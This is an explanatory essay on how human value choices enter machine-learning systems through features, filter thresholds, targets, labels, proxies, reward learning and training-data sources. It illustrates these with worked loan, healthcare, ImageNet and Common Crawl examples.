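# Where human value choices enter AI systems that learn their own representations

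## Features, learned representations and what makes a choice a value choice

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns from examples how to treat new cases. Older software followed rules that a programmer had written in full. With machine learning, people still decide which examples the program sees, what counts as a mistake and how bad each mistake is. Some of these decisions have a technically right answer, but others favour one group of people, one language or one purpose over another, and experiments cannot settle them. For decades, people also wrote down, one by one, the measurable properties of each case that a program would use. With deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots and image generators, engineers leave that choice to the training process, but they still make the other decisions, as well as some new ones.

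### From written features to learned ones

A feature is a measurable property of an input that a model uses to reach its output. Take a program that estimates how likely a web page is to be harmful. An engineer might choose three features by hand: the number of insults per thousand words, whether the page carries adult advertising (1 or 0), and whether a library or university hosts it (1 or 0). The usual notation for this list is φ(x), where x is the page and φ the recipe that turns a page into numbers. The program multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

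score = w·φ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + w₃φ₃(x)

Suppose that training on labelled pages has produced the weights w = (0.5, 1, −2). A novel in a library's online collection, with two insults per thousand words and no adult advertising, has φ(x) = (2, 0, 1), so its score is 1 + 0 − 2 = −1. The standard formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts this to a probability of about 0.27. The weights came from data, but the engineer chose φ, and anyone who reads φ knows everything the program can take into account. In the Princeton lecture *Deep Learning Basics*, Liang uses the same formula with a picture's colour histogram as φ, then asks why φ should not be learned as well.

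Deep learning does that. The formula becomes

score = w·φ_θ(x)

where θ stands for the adjustable numbers, or parameters, inside a neural network. The input passes through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the list before it, and the last list is φ_θ(x), the learned representation. Training looks for the w and θ that together make the average loss over the examples as small as possible, the loss being a number that measures how wrong an answer is. For a language model x is the text so far, the right answer is whatever comes next, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it. A procedure called backpropagation works out in which direction to nudge each parameter. Nobody names the entries of φ_θ(x). The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* notes that learned features can beat engineered ones where data are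 abundant, and that they may have no interpretation that anyone can easily explain.

In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues built a reader for handwritten digits that learned its own features from 16-by-16-pixel images. Their earlier system, as Sterkenburg recounts in *Values in Machine Learning* (December 2025), had relied on heavy processing of each image into feature vectors. People still chose the new system's training data and wiring. The digits came from envelopes that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York, and the program did poorly on writing styles missing from that mail. The wiring reflected the assumption that a detector useful in one part of an image will be useful in another. In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) argues against those who think such methods do without theory, on the grounds that a learner needs conceptual resources before it can infer anything.

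A language model takes more steps to build than a digit reader. They come roughly in this order:

1. Developers choose the sources of the training text, such as web crawls, books and computer code.
2. They run quality filters, rules or classifiers that decide which documents stay.
3. They fix the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model will read and write.
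4. They set mixture weights, the share of training that each source, language or subject gets.
5. In pretraining, the first and largest training stage, the model learns to predict this text, which yields a base model.
6. In post-training, people or other models judge which of two or more answers is better, and developers use these preference data to train a reward model, whose scores then guide the model's conduct.
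7. Many developers also write down principles and use them to produce or judge further training examples.

At no step does anyone edit φ_θ by hand. The developers change the material and the loss from which training derives it.

### The definition, and three things people run together

A value choice is a design decision that evidence and technical aims leave open, and whose options differ in whom or what they favour. Both conditions are necessary. LeCun's group had to pick a range from which to draw the network's random starting weights. Several ranges would have worked, but no letter writer stood to gain from the choice, so it was not a value choice. Fixing a bug that garbles every accented letter is not one either. The bug harms Vietnamese speakers and not English speakers, but nobody needs to weigh interests before fixing it. Using mail from Buffalo was a value choice, because another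 city's envelopes would also have worked, and the network reads more accurately for people whose handwriting resembles the sample.

Sterkenburg borrows the philosopher Zina Ward's distinction between the reason that moved someone to choose and the reason that would justify the choice. Ward's example is a politician who votes for better care of the elderly because he owns nursing homes, and who defends the vote, perhaps correctly, by citing gaps in healthcare. An engineer could likewise set a strict filter out of fear of lawsuits and defend it as protection for users. People write down the defence, so that is mostly what anyone who examines the decision later will find.

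People who talk about "the values in a model" tend to conflate decisions, inheritances and accidents. A designer imposes a value by making a decision, such as setting the harm filter to drop every page above a certain probability. An inherited value is a tendency that the model takes from its data, or from an earlier model, without anyone having decided on it. If the people who labelled the filter's examples marked coarse jokes as harmful in one dialect but not equally coarse jokes in another, the filter will do the same. A filter may also, by accident, do things that were in neither the plan nor the labels. Suppose no one ever marked medical advice as harmful, but the network learned from pornographic pages to react to anatomical words and now drops pages about breast cancer. Nobody chose or foresaw this, and reading the labels would not have revealed it.

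Once a developer discovers an inherited tendency, leaving it in place is a decision. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024), observes that a program that follows the patterns of an unjust society will reproduce them, while a program that ignores those patterns will predict that society badly. Choosing whether to inherit or abandon them is therefore itself a value-laden commitment.

### Inductive risk

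A conclusion drawn from examples can be wrong, however many examples support it. Anyone who acts on it accepts some chance of error, and how much is acceptable depends on the consequences of the error. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, and Richard Rudner gave it a classic statement in 1953. Johnson applies it to a program that recognises human shapes. An accuracy of 75% is annoying but tolerable if the program switches on office lights, and unacceptable if a self-driving car relies on it to avoid pedestrians.

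The harm filter shows where the value judgement sits in the arithmetic. Let p be the probability that a page is harmful, c_good the cost of losing a good page and c_bad the cost of keeping a bad one. Removing the page has an expected cost of (1 − p)·c_good, because the page may have been fine. Keeping it has an expected cost of p·c_bad. Removal is cheaper when (1 − p)·c_good < p·c_bad, which rearranges to

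p > c_good / (c_good + c_bad)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general form of this threshold, and *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) gives the version with two costs. The threshold is 0.5 when the costs are equal and drops to 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1 when keeping a bad page is nine times as costly as losing a good one. The library's novel, at 0.27, stays in the training data under the first threshold and is removed under the second.

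If the probabilities are accurate, about 270 of a thousand pages like this one are harmful and 730 are not. If keeping a harmful page is as bad as removing a harmless one, keeping them all gives a total loss of 270 and removing them all gives 730. If it is nine times as bad, keeping them all gives 2,430 and removing them all still gives 730. A better classifier would distinguish harmful pages from harmless ones more often, leaving fewer in doubt, but it would not determine whether keeping one harmful page is as bad as removing nine harmless ones.

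The ratio mostly comes from outside the program. Ling and Sheng remark that work on the subject usually assumes the costs are given and known. The current documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used software library, has a credit example in which accepting a bad risk is five times as costly as turning away a good one, and the program takes that figure as an input. By the formula, the lender should refuse anyone whose probability of default exceeds one in six. Elkan had examined the cost table that came with this German credit dataset and found it incoherent because it measures the bank's losses from two different starting points. A bank can repair the table using its financial records, but those records can't determine whether the loss to a creditworthy applicant it turns away should count too, and no such records exist for the harm filter.

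As Elkan points out, standard learning methods implicitly use a threshold of 0.5, which treats both errors as equally bad, so leaving the threshold alone is still a value choice. The relative weight of the two errors can also be set less visibly, through the training data. By a theorem of Elkan's, an engineer who wants the decisions of a 0.1 threshold can keep the default of 0.5 and cut the harmless training examples to a ninth of their number. Elkan advised against this for the common methods of the time, on which rebalancing had little effect, and recommended training on the data as they are and computing the decision explicitly from the probabilities. This also makes the value choice easier to find later, since a threshold is a single number in a file.

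Richard Jeffrey objected to this argument in 1956, suggesting that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses and can instead report probabilities and let others decide. Rudner had already answered that "the probability is p" is itself a hypothesis someone has to accept, and philosophers still argue over whether that answer works. Johnson grants that reporting probabilities might leave a narrow value-free zone, but adds that most programs go on to classify, and that judges who see a defendant's risk score do change their rulings. Jeffrey's suggestion helps little with a filter, because even if its maker reports only a probability of 0.27, the page must still be either included in the training data or left out.

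### Is everything a value choice?

Values enter through inductive risk when someone acts on a prediction. Johnson argues that they also enter through the methods that produce the prediction. Any finite set of examples fits many different rules, so a learner needs assumptions that the examples do not contain. Defenders of value-free science allow assumptions that reflect epistemic values, which are supposed to lead towards truth. These are typically the values on Thomas Kuhn's list, namely accuracy, consistency, breadth, simplicity and fruitfulness. Their ideal is to keep moral, political and practical considerations out of the inference itself.

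Johnson, building on the philosopher Helen Longino, denies that anyone can maintain this distinction. An engineer explaining why a simple model is preferable to a flexible one will soon bring up what the program is for and who will use it. A preference for simplicity also reflects the society around it. When the sleeping pill Ambien came on the US market in 1992, the recommended dose was the same for men and women because researchers had treated the male metabolism as standard. Twenty years later it emerged that women had been taking nearly twice the dose they should, and that many were driving the next morning with the drug still in their blood. Johnson interprets the mistake as a preference for simplicity that absorbed an existing privilege, though it is equally a harm that nobody chose or foresaw.

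Dotan (2020), in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, reaches a similar conclusion through mathematics. The argument starts from a "no free lunch" theorem, according to which every learning method, including random guessing, does equally well when averaged over all possible datasets. For example, three pages that a classifier has not seen can be harmful or harmless in eight combinations, and any three guesses, whatever method produced them, get 1.5 right on average across the eight. So accuracy alone cannot favour one hypothesis over another unless someone first assumes something about the world. Simplicity and the other epistemic virtues were supposed to matter because they promote accuracy, so they cannot settle the choice either, and Dotan proposes non-epistemic values as the natural way to make it. In an earlier outline, *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic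 Values* (2018), Dotan argues that values would then be essential to all reasoning from examples, in physics as much as in social policy.

Sterkenburg thinks both arguments are too hasty. The theorem's average gives all eight combinations equal weight, which amounts to assuming that the labels were set by coin tosses and there was nothing to learn. The weaker result that every learning method does badly in some situations survives this objection. Every method therefore needs an inductive bias, a leaning towards some answers over others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, point out that the theorems presuppose purely data-driven learning algorithms, each with a bias of its own that needs justifying. They instead distinguish a general learning rule from the bias people give it for a particular subject. The reason for that bias can then be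 a belief about the subject. The digit reader's designers based its wiring on what they knew about shapes because they expected this to make it more accurate.

For the general rule Sterkenburg offers a different kind of justification. The digit reader approximates a rule known as empirical risk minimisation: from a class of candidate models, take the one with the fewest errors on the training examples. Statistical learning theory provides a guarantee for it. If the class is limited enough, and the examples are independent draws from a single source, then with enough of them the rule will very probably pick a model almost as accurate as the best in the class. That holds whatever the source is, and it is a reason to use the rule that has nothing to do with anyone's politics. (It fits today's models less well. Very large networks ignore the advice to keep the class small and still generalise,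 and Sterkenburg acknowledges that theory has yet to explain why.)

As Sterkenburg says, none of this amounts to a defence of value-free machine learning. The designers of the digit reader measured error by squared differences because a plain count of mistakes gives the training procedure no slope to follow. They chose the starting weights for convenience too. Sterkenburg calls such choices "epistemically unforced", a phrase from the philosopher Wendy Parker, and leaves open whether convenience is a value in the relevant sense. Sterkenburg also sets aside inductive risk, while noting that most philosophers consider it the best argument against value-freedom.

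When applied to a language model, the two positions overlap more than the papers' titles suggest. Johnson and Sterkenburg would both count the choice of training text and the threshold of a filter as value choices. Johnson would add the loss function, the type of model and even the general learning rule, since each rests on assumptions that need defending in some social context. Dotan's argument covers any procedure for preferring one hypothesis to another, and so every learning algorithm. Sterkenburg would describe the learning rule as epistemically justified, the architecture as epistemically motivated with convenience mixed in, and the loss function as a real mixture of epistemic and other considerations. The definition of a value choice given earlier supports Sterkenburg on most of this, because it depends on who gains, and for a starting weight there is usually no answer. This conclusion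 is provisional, since a network's size would become a value choice if someone showed that shrinking the network reduces accuracy first for speakers of rare languages.

Many writers on the ethics of machine learning now consider the broad question settled. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* declares the value-free ideal "dead and buried" in the field and asks which influences of values are legitimate. That question is hard to answer without sorting decisions as Sterkenburg does, because if every decision is equally value-laden, the label doesn't help us decide which ones to examine.

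### What influential papers praise

A whole field can also lean in one direction without any single engineer deciding on it. Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, apply this to the switch from written to learned features. They argue that the criteria researchers use to compare types of model carry social and political values, so success by those criteria is not purely objective progress. They apply this argument to the 2012 ImageNet challenge, a contest in recognising what is in photographs, where deep learning's success is a common explanation for its rise.

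Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) looked for such criteria in published papers in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*. They took the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, for 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and identified 59 values by noting every property that a sentence presented as desirable.

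| Value | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalisation | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |
| Autonomy, justice, respect for persons | 0% |

Of the 100 papers, 68 mentioned no societal need, 17 named one without connecting it to the work, 11 made some connection and 4 argued rigorously for the connection. Two papers mentioned possible negative effects, but only one discussed them. Authors from large technology companies appeared on 13% of the papers from the earlier two years and 47% of those from the later two. Including funding ties raises the later figure to 66%.

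Anyone who measures performance with a plain average makes a value choice, probably without noticing it, even though performance looks like the most neutral entry on the list. Birhane and colleagues object that the papers always measured performance as correctness averaged over individual cases, with equal weight for each, and never discussed the alternatives. In a made-up example, 95% of the test cases come from one group and 5% from another. A model that is right 98% of the time for the large group and 60% for the small one averages 96.1%. A second model, with 95% and 90%, averages only 94.75%, although it makes a quarter as many mistakes on the small group.

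The counts deserve more confidence than the interpretation. Two annotators read 40% of the papers independently and agreed on 87% of their sentence-level judgements, but their agreement on which values appeared in a given paper was only moderate (a kappa of 0.45, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). They agreed much more closely on the ranking of values across the whole set. Birhane and colleagues also conclude that the leading values, as the papers define them, tend to centralise power. They base this on a close reading of passages, which other readers could weigh differently. For instance, 84% of the papers present efficiency as a value, but only 15% of those value needing few resources, and none presents evidence that efficiency would help communities with little computing power. The sample was deliberately limited to famous papers and ends in 2019. It also reflects what authors thought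 reviewers wanted to hear, which may not match what they decided when they built a system.

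## Where values entered when people wrote the features

Authors' praise in their papers is indirect evidence of what they decide when they build something. Hand-built systems offer more direct evidence, because someone had to write down the features and make several other decisions before training could begin. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) lists these decisions as part of an analysis of how an employer could discriminate through a program without anyone intending it. The list covers the target that the program predicts, the labelled examples, the features, and proxies, which are features that stand in for a trait the designer has left out.

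### Target, labels, features, proxies

An employer who wants "good" staff has to turn that into something a program can predict, such as first-year sales, a manager's rating or the number of months before someone quits. Reasonable people will disagree about the definition, and each version can affect protected groups differently, as Barocas and Selbst explained in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), addressed to the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Judging staff by how long they stay counts against anyone who leaves to look after a child or a parent, even though the measure sounds neutral.

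Labels are the recorded right answers that the program learns from, and in hiring they are often somebody's earlier decisions. If an employer has consistently turned down graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges, the program will learn to turn them down too. *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (Barocas, 2019) points out that a program trained on tainted examples seems to perform well, because standard tests use the same records as the right answers. The sample can also be lopsided. If few older employees appear in the records, and those who excel have different credentials from their younger colleagues, the program will mostly learn to look for the younger employees' credentials.

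The next decision is how much detail to collect. An employer can look up the reputation of an applicant's university for free, but it may reveal little about the applicant's skills. Members of some protected groups graduate from famous universities at lower rates, so an employer who relies on reputation will more often overlook good candidates from those groups. More detailed information would help, but it costs more to collect. Barocas and Selbst leave open whether that cost justifies assessing some groups less accurately.

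Proxies cause problems even when the target, labels and features are all sound. Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would quit, found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. Because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, distance can also indicate race, so Evolv removed it, but other companies kept it. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to determine how strongly a feature must correlate with a protected group to be worrying, or how useful it must be to justify using it anyway. An employer could also choose proxies deliberately to hide prejudice, but Barocas and Selbst consider unintentional discrimination the more pressing problem because it is probably far more common.

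### What an auditor can read off a loan formula

Suppose a lender estimates the chance that an applicant will default from three features:

- φ₁, the number of payments missed in the past two years
- φ₂, the number of years in the current job
- φ₃, which is 1 if the applicant lives in a postcode where many earlier borrowers defaulted, and 0 otherwise

Training on old loans has produced the weights w = (0.8, −0.4, 0.8), so

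score = 0.8φ₁ − 0.4φ₂ + 0.8φ₃

and 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts the score to a probability, as it did for the harm filter. As in the earlier credit example, the lender refuses anyone whose probability of default exceeds one in six. That corresponds to a score above −1.61.

Two applicants have each missed one payment and held their current job for seven years. The first lives outside the listed postcodes, scores 0.8 − 2.8 = −2.0, has an estimated 12% chance of default and gets the loan. The second lives in a listed postcode, scores −1.2, has an estimated 23% chance of default and is refused.

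An auditor who has only the formula can explain the refusal completely. The address made the difference, and it counts as much against an applicant as one missed payment or two fewer years in the job. The second applicant would have got the loan with no missed payments, or with a little over one more year in the job. The auditor can also draw conclusions about people who have never applied. Neither missed payments nor an address can lower the score, so nobody with four years or less in their job can get a loan, however clean their record. That excludes most people in their early twenties and many parents who have recently gone back to work, which the designer may never have noticed.

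The formula doesn't show how people defined the target or where the labels came from. "Default" could mean one late instalment or the loss of a house. The labels come from old loans, so they cover only people the bank approved. Gillis (2022) notes in *The Input Fallacy* that nobody observes whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

### How an excluded trait comes back

The formula also doesn't show what the postcode stands for. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids US lenders to discriminate by race, sex, marital status, age and several other traits. A lender can prove that it left such a trait out of φ, whereas a loan officer who has met the applicant can't prove that they ignored it. But if the trait helps to predict default, training will recover part of it from correlated features such as the postcode.

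For a linear formula the algebra is short. Let a be 1 for members of some group and 0 for everyone else, and suppose that a formula including a would give it the weight β. Let γ·φ be the best linear guess at a from the remaining features. If the lender deletes a and trains again, the weights change from w to

w_new = w + βγ

This is exact for ordinary linear regression and roughly right for the loan formula. Suppose β is 1.0, the postcode's own weight is 0.2, and the group's share of residents is 60 percentage points higher in listed postcodes, other features being equal. The postcode's weight then becomes 0.2 + 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.8, the figure in the example. An auditor who sees 0.8 can't tell whether the address itself matters that much or whether three quarters of the weight comes from the postcode standing in for group membership.

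Gillis tested how well ordinary mortgage data can predict a trait that has been excluded from it. Using records from the Boston Federal Reserve, Gillis predicted whether applicants were older than the area's median age and, separately, their marital status, each time from all the other variables. Gillis scored the predictions by the probability that they ranked a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction would score 1. The score was 0.84 for age and 0.9 for marital status. Most of the variables were traditional, so Gillis expects lenders with richer data to predict these traits even more accurately. A particular lender's model need not use this information, but it can whenever doing so would reduce its errors.

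Evidence of actual use is harder to interpret. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) examines a model trained to predict default from financial variables alone and finds that these variables affect its estimates differently for men and women. The paper treats this as evidence that gender has leaked into the model, but ordinary differences between men's and women's finances could produce the same pattern.

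Removing the proxies too would leave few features. Income, credit score and debt all correlate with race, and US lenders routinely use all three to judge whether someone can repay, according to *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025). Many institutions keep green, yellow and red lists of variables. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) reports that it is still unclear where to draw the lines so that they suit different demographic groups. The paper also describes complex proxies, which are sets of features that together reveal a trait. An inspector who checks variables one at a time could miss them.

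A stricter regulator could allow only variables from an approved list. Gillis argues that this sacrifices a lot of accuracy and can entrench disadvantage, because the classic variables on such a list are also proxies. Even deleting the protected trait can widen the gap between groups. For example, if a short time in the job predicts default for men but mostly reflects a career break for women, a formula that omits sex has to penalise both alike. Gillis calls the faith in checking a program's inputs "the input fallacy" and recommends that regulators test its outputs.

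### Predicting cost in place of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a 2019 study by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, showed how much changing the target can matter when the features stay the same. It examined one of the most widely used commercial programs for choosing which patients in US health systems get extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The program's features came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and detailed costs, but specifically excluded race. Its target was the patient's total medical cost in the current year, used as a measure of how much care the patient needed.

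The researchers had the program's inputs and scores as well as health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Measured by cost, which it was built to predict, the program treated the two groups about equally. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, above which the hospital enrolled people automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost would underestimate how ill Black patients were. The paper gives likely reasons for the difference in cost, including poverty, difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and the way doctors perceive Black patients.

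The researchers estimated the effect on enrolment by simulating the replacement of healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual state of health, which no program would have in advance, and counted every chronic condition equally, so it is a better measure of the gap than of what a developer could achieve.

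In a second experiment, the researchers trained new models in the same way, again without race, and changed only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year. The cost model was better at finding expensive patients, since its highest-risk group accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for the other model's.

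Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that cost was a reasonable target, because the care programme exists partly to save money and the rest of the industry used cost too. Choosing it was also a value choice, as defined earlier, because the developer could have defended either target and each would have given the nurse to different patients. Doctors made the final decision for patients below the automatic cut-off, but this barely changed the share of Black patients. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose randomly among patients with similar scores.

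Anyone could have confirmed from the feature list that race was absent, but finding the problem took health records that the program did not use and access to a commercial product, which outsiders seldom get. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that Obermeyer's team later worked with the developer on a remedy. So people could see how hand-built systems combined their features, but it was much harder to see what those features stood for or whom the target favoured.

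### Machines that learn a goal

In the loan and hospital examples, the designers chose the target. Some robots have to learn it from people. The owner of a household robot can show it how to carry a cup of coffee more easily than write down what makes one way of carrying it better than another. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from such demonstrations to a reward function, which gives each situation s a number for how desirable it is. Early methods used the same kind of formula as the lender:

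R(s) = w·φ(s)

The designer chose the features φ, and the demonstrations determined their weights w. The 2008 maximum entropy version assumes that people choose a path τ with probability proportional to e^R(τ), where R(τ) is the total reward along the path, so they usually choose good paths but sometimes make mistakes. The algorithm repeatedly adds up each feature along the demonstrated paths, subtracts the total expected under the current weights, and moves the weights in the direction of the difference. If people hold the cup more upright than the robot currently would, the weight on uprightness goes up.

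Two situations with the same feature values get the same reward whatever the weights w are, and more demonstrations can't change that. Suppose φ includes the cup's tilt and its height above the table, but nothing about the laptop. The learned reward then can't penalize the robot for holding coffee over the keyboard. If the owner pushes the arm away from the laptop and happens to lift it, the update will treat the push as a preference for holding the cup higher.

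A hand-written feature can also settle a question that the weights seem to leave open. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) used a driving simulator with four hand-coded features, for staying in lane, keeping speed, heading straight and avoiding another car. The speed feature was −(v − 1)², where v is the car's speed, and the weights could not be negative. The weights could therefore make speed matter more for one person than for another, but the feature always scored v = 1 highest, even for people who would rather go slower.

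Katz and colleagues then let a small neural network learn a fifth feature from 70 of each participant's choices between pairs of drives. On 75 further pairs, the five features together predicted the choices of 14 out of 15 participants better than the original four did, with improvements of 2% to 21%. The exception was the participant whose choices the original four already predicted best. The new feature made the model somewhat harder to interpret, because it depended on four inputs at once and the researchers could plot it only in slices.

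From about 2016, deep inverse reinforcement learning removed the need for people to list the features. A network computes the reward directly from the raw state, such as the positions of the robot's joints and nearby objects. The reward can then depend on anything in those data, but many different rewards fit a handful of demonstrations. Someone who carries a cup around a laptop might want to protect the laptop, or might just like curved paths. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) argue in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* that separating such explanations takes large amounts of varied data. As a compromise, they propose that people teach the features one at a time.

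To teach "close to the laptop", a person guides the arm from directly above the laptop to a comfortable distance away. This recording is called a feature trace, and the feature should decrease along it. Nobody has to supply exact values, since every earlier state should simply rank above every later one. A trace of 31 states, the average length in the experiments, gives 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 such comparisons. A small network φ then learns to satisfy them, with the probability that state s ranks above state s′ given by

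P(s > s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

(Reward models for chatbots apply the same formula to whole answers.) Once the features are in place, a few demonstrations or corrections are enough to set the weights. The robot can also detect a missing feature. It compares the person's push with the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If the person pushed much harder than that, the robot asks for a new feature.

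The experiments used a robot arm with seven joints and compared this method with deep inverse reinforcement learning. Bobu and colleagues scored each method on how closely its reward matched one they had defined. When the robot lacked one feature and an expert taught it that feature, their method got closer to the defined reward than the deep method did at every amount of data. The same was true when the teachers were 12 novices dragging a simulated arm with a mouse, even though the deep method learned from expert demonstrations on the real robot.

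When the robot began with no features and experts taught it, the deep method eventually learned a reward that depended on a single simple feature, but it did worse when two or three features mattered. With novice teachers there was no reliable difference. Most of the novices had a technical background. They also knew in advance which features to teach, so the study did not test whether people can identify what they care about. Bobu and colleagues suspect that something as abstract as comfort may be too hard to demonstrate in a trace.

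*Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024) automates the choice of features but keeps the reward as a formula people can read. The program starts with a large set of simple functions of the state and keeps those that best predict how probable an expert's path is. For four simulated walking and running robots, this left between 10 and 20 weights, while the neural networks it was compared with had 609 parameters. The robots also performed better than with features picked by hand. Changing the weight of one speed term made a robot run faster or slower on average, though its speed varied a lot. Someone who disliked the learned goal could edit it, which is much harder with 609 unnamed parameters.

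### After the feature list

Deep learning automates only part of one decision on Barocas and Selbst's list, the choice of features. Designers still decide which raw data the network receives. Bobu's group, for example, had to train each feature on either positions or orientations, because chance correlations between the two interfered with the network's learning. People also still choose the target, the labels and the loss. A deep network would not have helped the hospital's Black patients, because predicting cost more accurately would have reproduced the gap between cost and illness more accurately. Proxies also remain, but people no longer have a list of named variables to mark green or red.

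Word embeddings provided some of the first evidence of what networks learn when nobody writes the features. An embedding represents each word as a list of a few hundred numbers, which a program learns from the words that occur near it in a large collection of text. Words with similar uses get similar lists, and the difference between two lists can express a relation, such as the one between "king" and "queen". In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) searched an embedding trained on Google News for pairs of words that differ in the same way as "she" and "he". Ten crowd workers rated each of 150 pairs. At least half of them judged 29 pairs to be stereotypes, including "nurse" and "surgeon", and 72 to be appropriate. The individual examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because the search could return only pairs of different words and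 so could not have matched "surgeon" with itself.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, used a measure that avoids this problem. They took each word's average similarity to one set of words, such as pleasant ones, and subtracted its average similarity to an opposite set. In an embedding trained on web pages, names typical of white Americans scored as more pleasant than names typical of Black Americans. When they compared 50 occupations with female and male words, the scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in US labour statistics. The program had not been given those statistics and had worked only from which words occur near each other.

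## Choosing the sources of training data

The word embeddings picked up their stereotypes from Google News and web pages, and training on a different collection might have produced different associations. Modern training collections are too large for anyone to read before using them, so the people who build them make many of their value choices when they choose a procedure for gathering text or pictures.

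### A borrowed list of words

ImageNet, the photo collection used in the 2012 image recognition contest, took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns by meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, where a coffee table, for example, is a kind of table. ImageNet's builders searched for each noun on several image search engines, in several languages. Only about one result in ten showed the right thing, so they paid online workers to pick out those pictures. The full collection has 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. Because WordNet lists many words for people, such as occupations, nationalities and insults, ImageNet ended up with 2,832 categories of people, though no one had asked which kinds of people a computer should recognise.

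Ten years later, a group that included two of ImageNet's creators reviewed those categories in *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019). They asked 12 graduate students from four countries to flag any category that was offensive in itself, such as a slur, or that could offend when applied to a stranger's photograph, such as a religion or a sexual orientation. The students flagged 1,593 of the 2,832 categories, and the flagged categories held 600,040 images. The original team had already deleted the entries that WordNet's definitions marked as derogatory, so the students were flagging categories that team had missed or had not thought to look for. The group judged that only 158 of the remaining 1,239 categories could be recognised by sight. A photograph can't show that someone is a philanthropist, for example, so the pictures in that category mostly reflect what the workers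 thought philanthropists look like.

The damage was smaller than the counts suggest, because most research used the contest's 1,000 categories, only three of which were people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player). The review also relied on the judgement of a dozen students in one department. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that offensiveness is subjective and changes over time, and they planned to let the public report further categories. Still, although the networks trained on ImageNet learned their own features, what they were supposed to recognise was determined by a list written for another purpose, in plain English and short enough to read.

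### How a crawler ranks the web

Language models don't need categories, because the next word in the text serves as the right answer. Their builders can therefore use almost any text, and most of what they use comes from Common Crawl, a small California nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008. Common Crawl estimates, in a submission to a British copyright consultation, that it supplies 70–90% of the training tokens for nearly all large language models. It has an interest in giving a high figure, but the estimate is plausible. More than 80% of the tokens collected for GPT-3 came from its archive, according to *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024), which is based on interviews with Common Crawl's director and main engineer.

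A crawler is a program that downloads pages, notes the links on them and adds any new addresses to a list. Common Crawl's list held 25 billion addresses in August 2023, and each monthly crawl stops at about three billion. Since 2017 the organisation has chosen among them mainly by harmonic centrality, a score for each domain (a site such as a newspaper's). Let d(u, v) be the smallest number of links that lead from domain u to domain v. The score of v is then

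H(v) = Σ 1/d(u, v)

summed over all the other domains u. A domain that links directly to v adds 1, a domain two links away adds 1/2, and a domain with no path to v adds nothing.

Suppose 200 domains link to an established newspaper and another 1,000 are two links away. Ignoring longer paths, the newspaper's score is 200 + 1,000/2 = 700. A new site in a small language has 4 direct links and 30 domains two links away, so it scores 4 + 30/2 = 19. If a portal with 1,000 incoming links of its own now links to the new site, the site's score rises by 1 + 1,000/2 = 501, to 520, the same increase it would get from 501 links from sites that nobody links to.

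A higher score makes the crawler more likely to visit a domain and to take more of its pages. The crawler gives extra priority to new addresses and those it has not visited for a while, yet about half of the addresses in a monthly crawl have appeared in earlier ones. Older sites have had longer to collect links, so the ranking probably favours them, although Baack did not measure this. Most of the archive is in English, partly because the crawler runs in the United States and sites with several languages tend to send it their English version.

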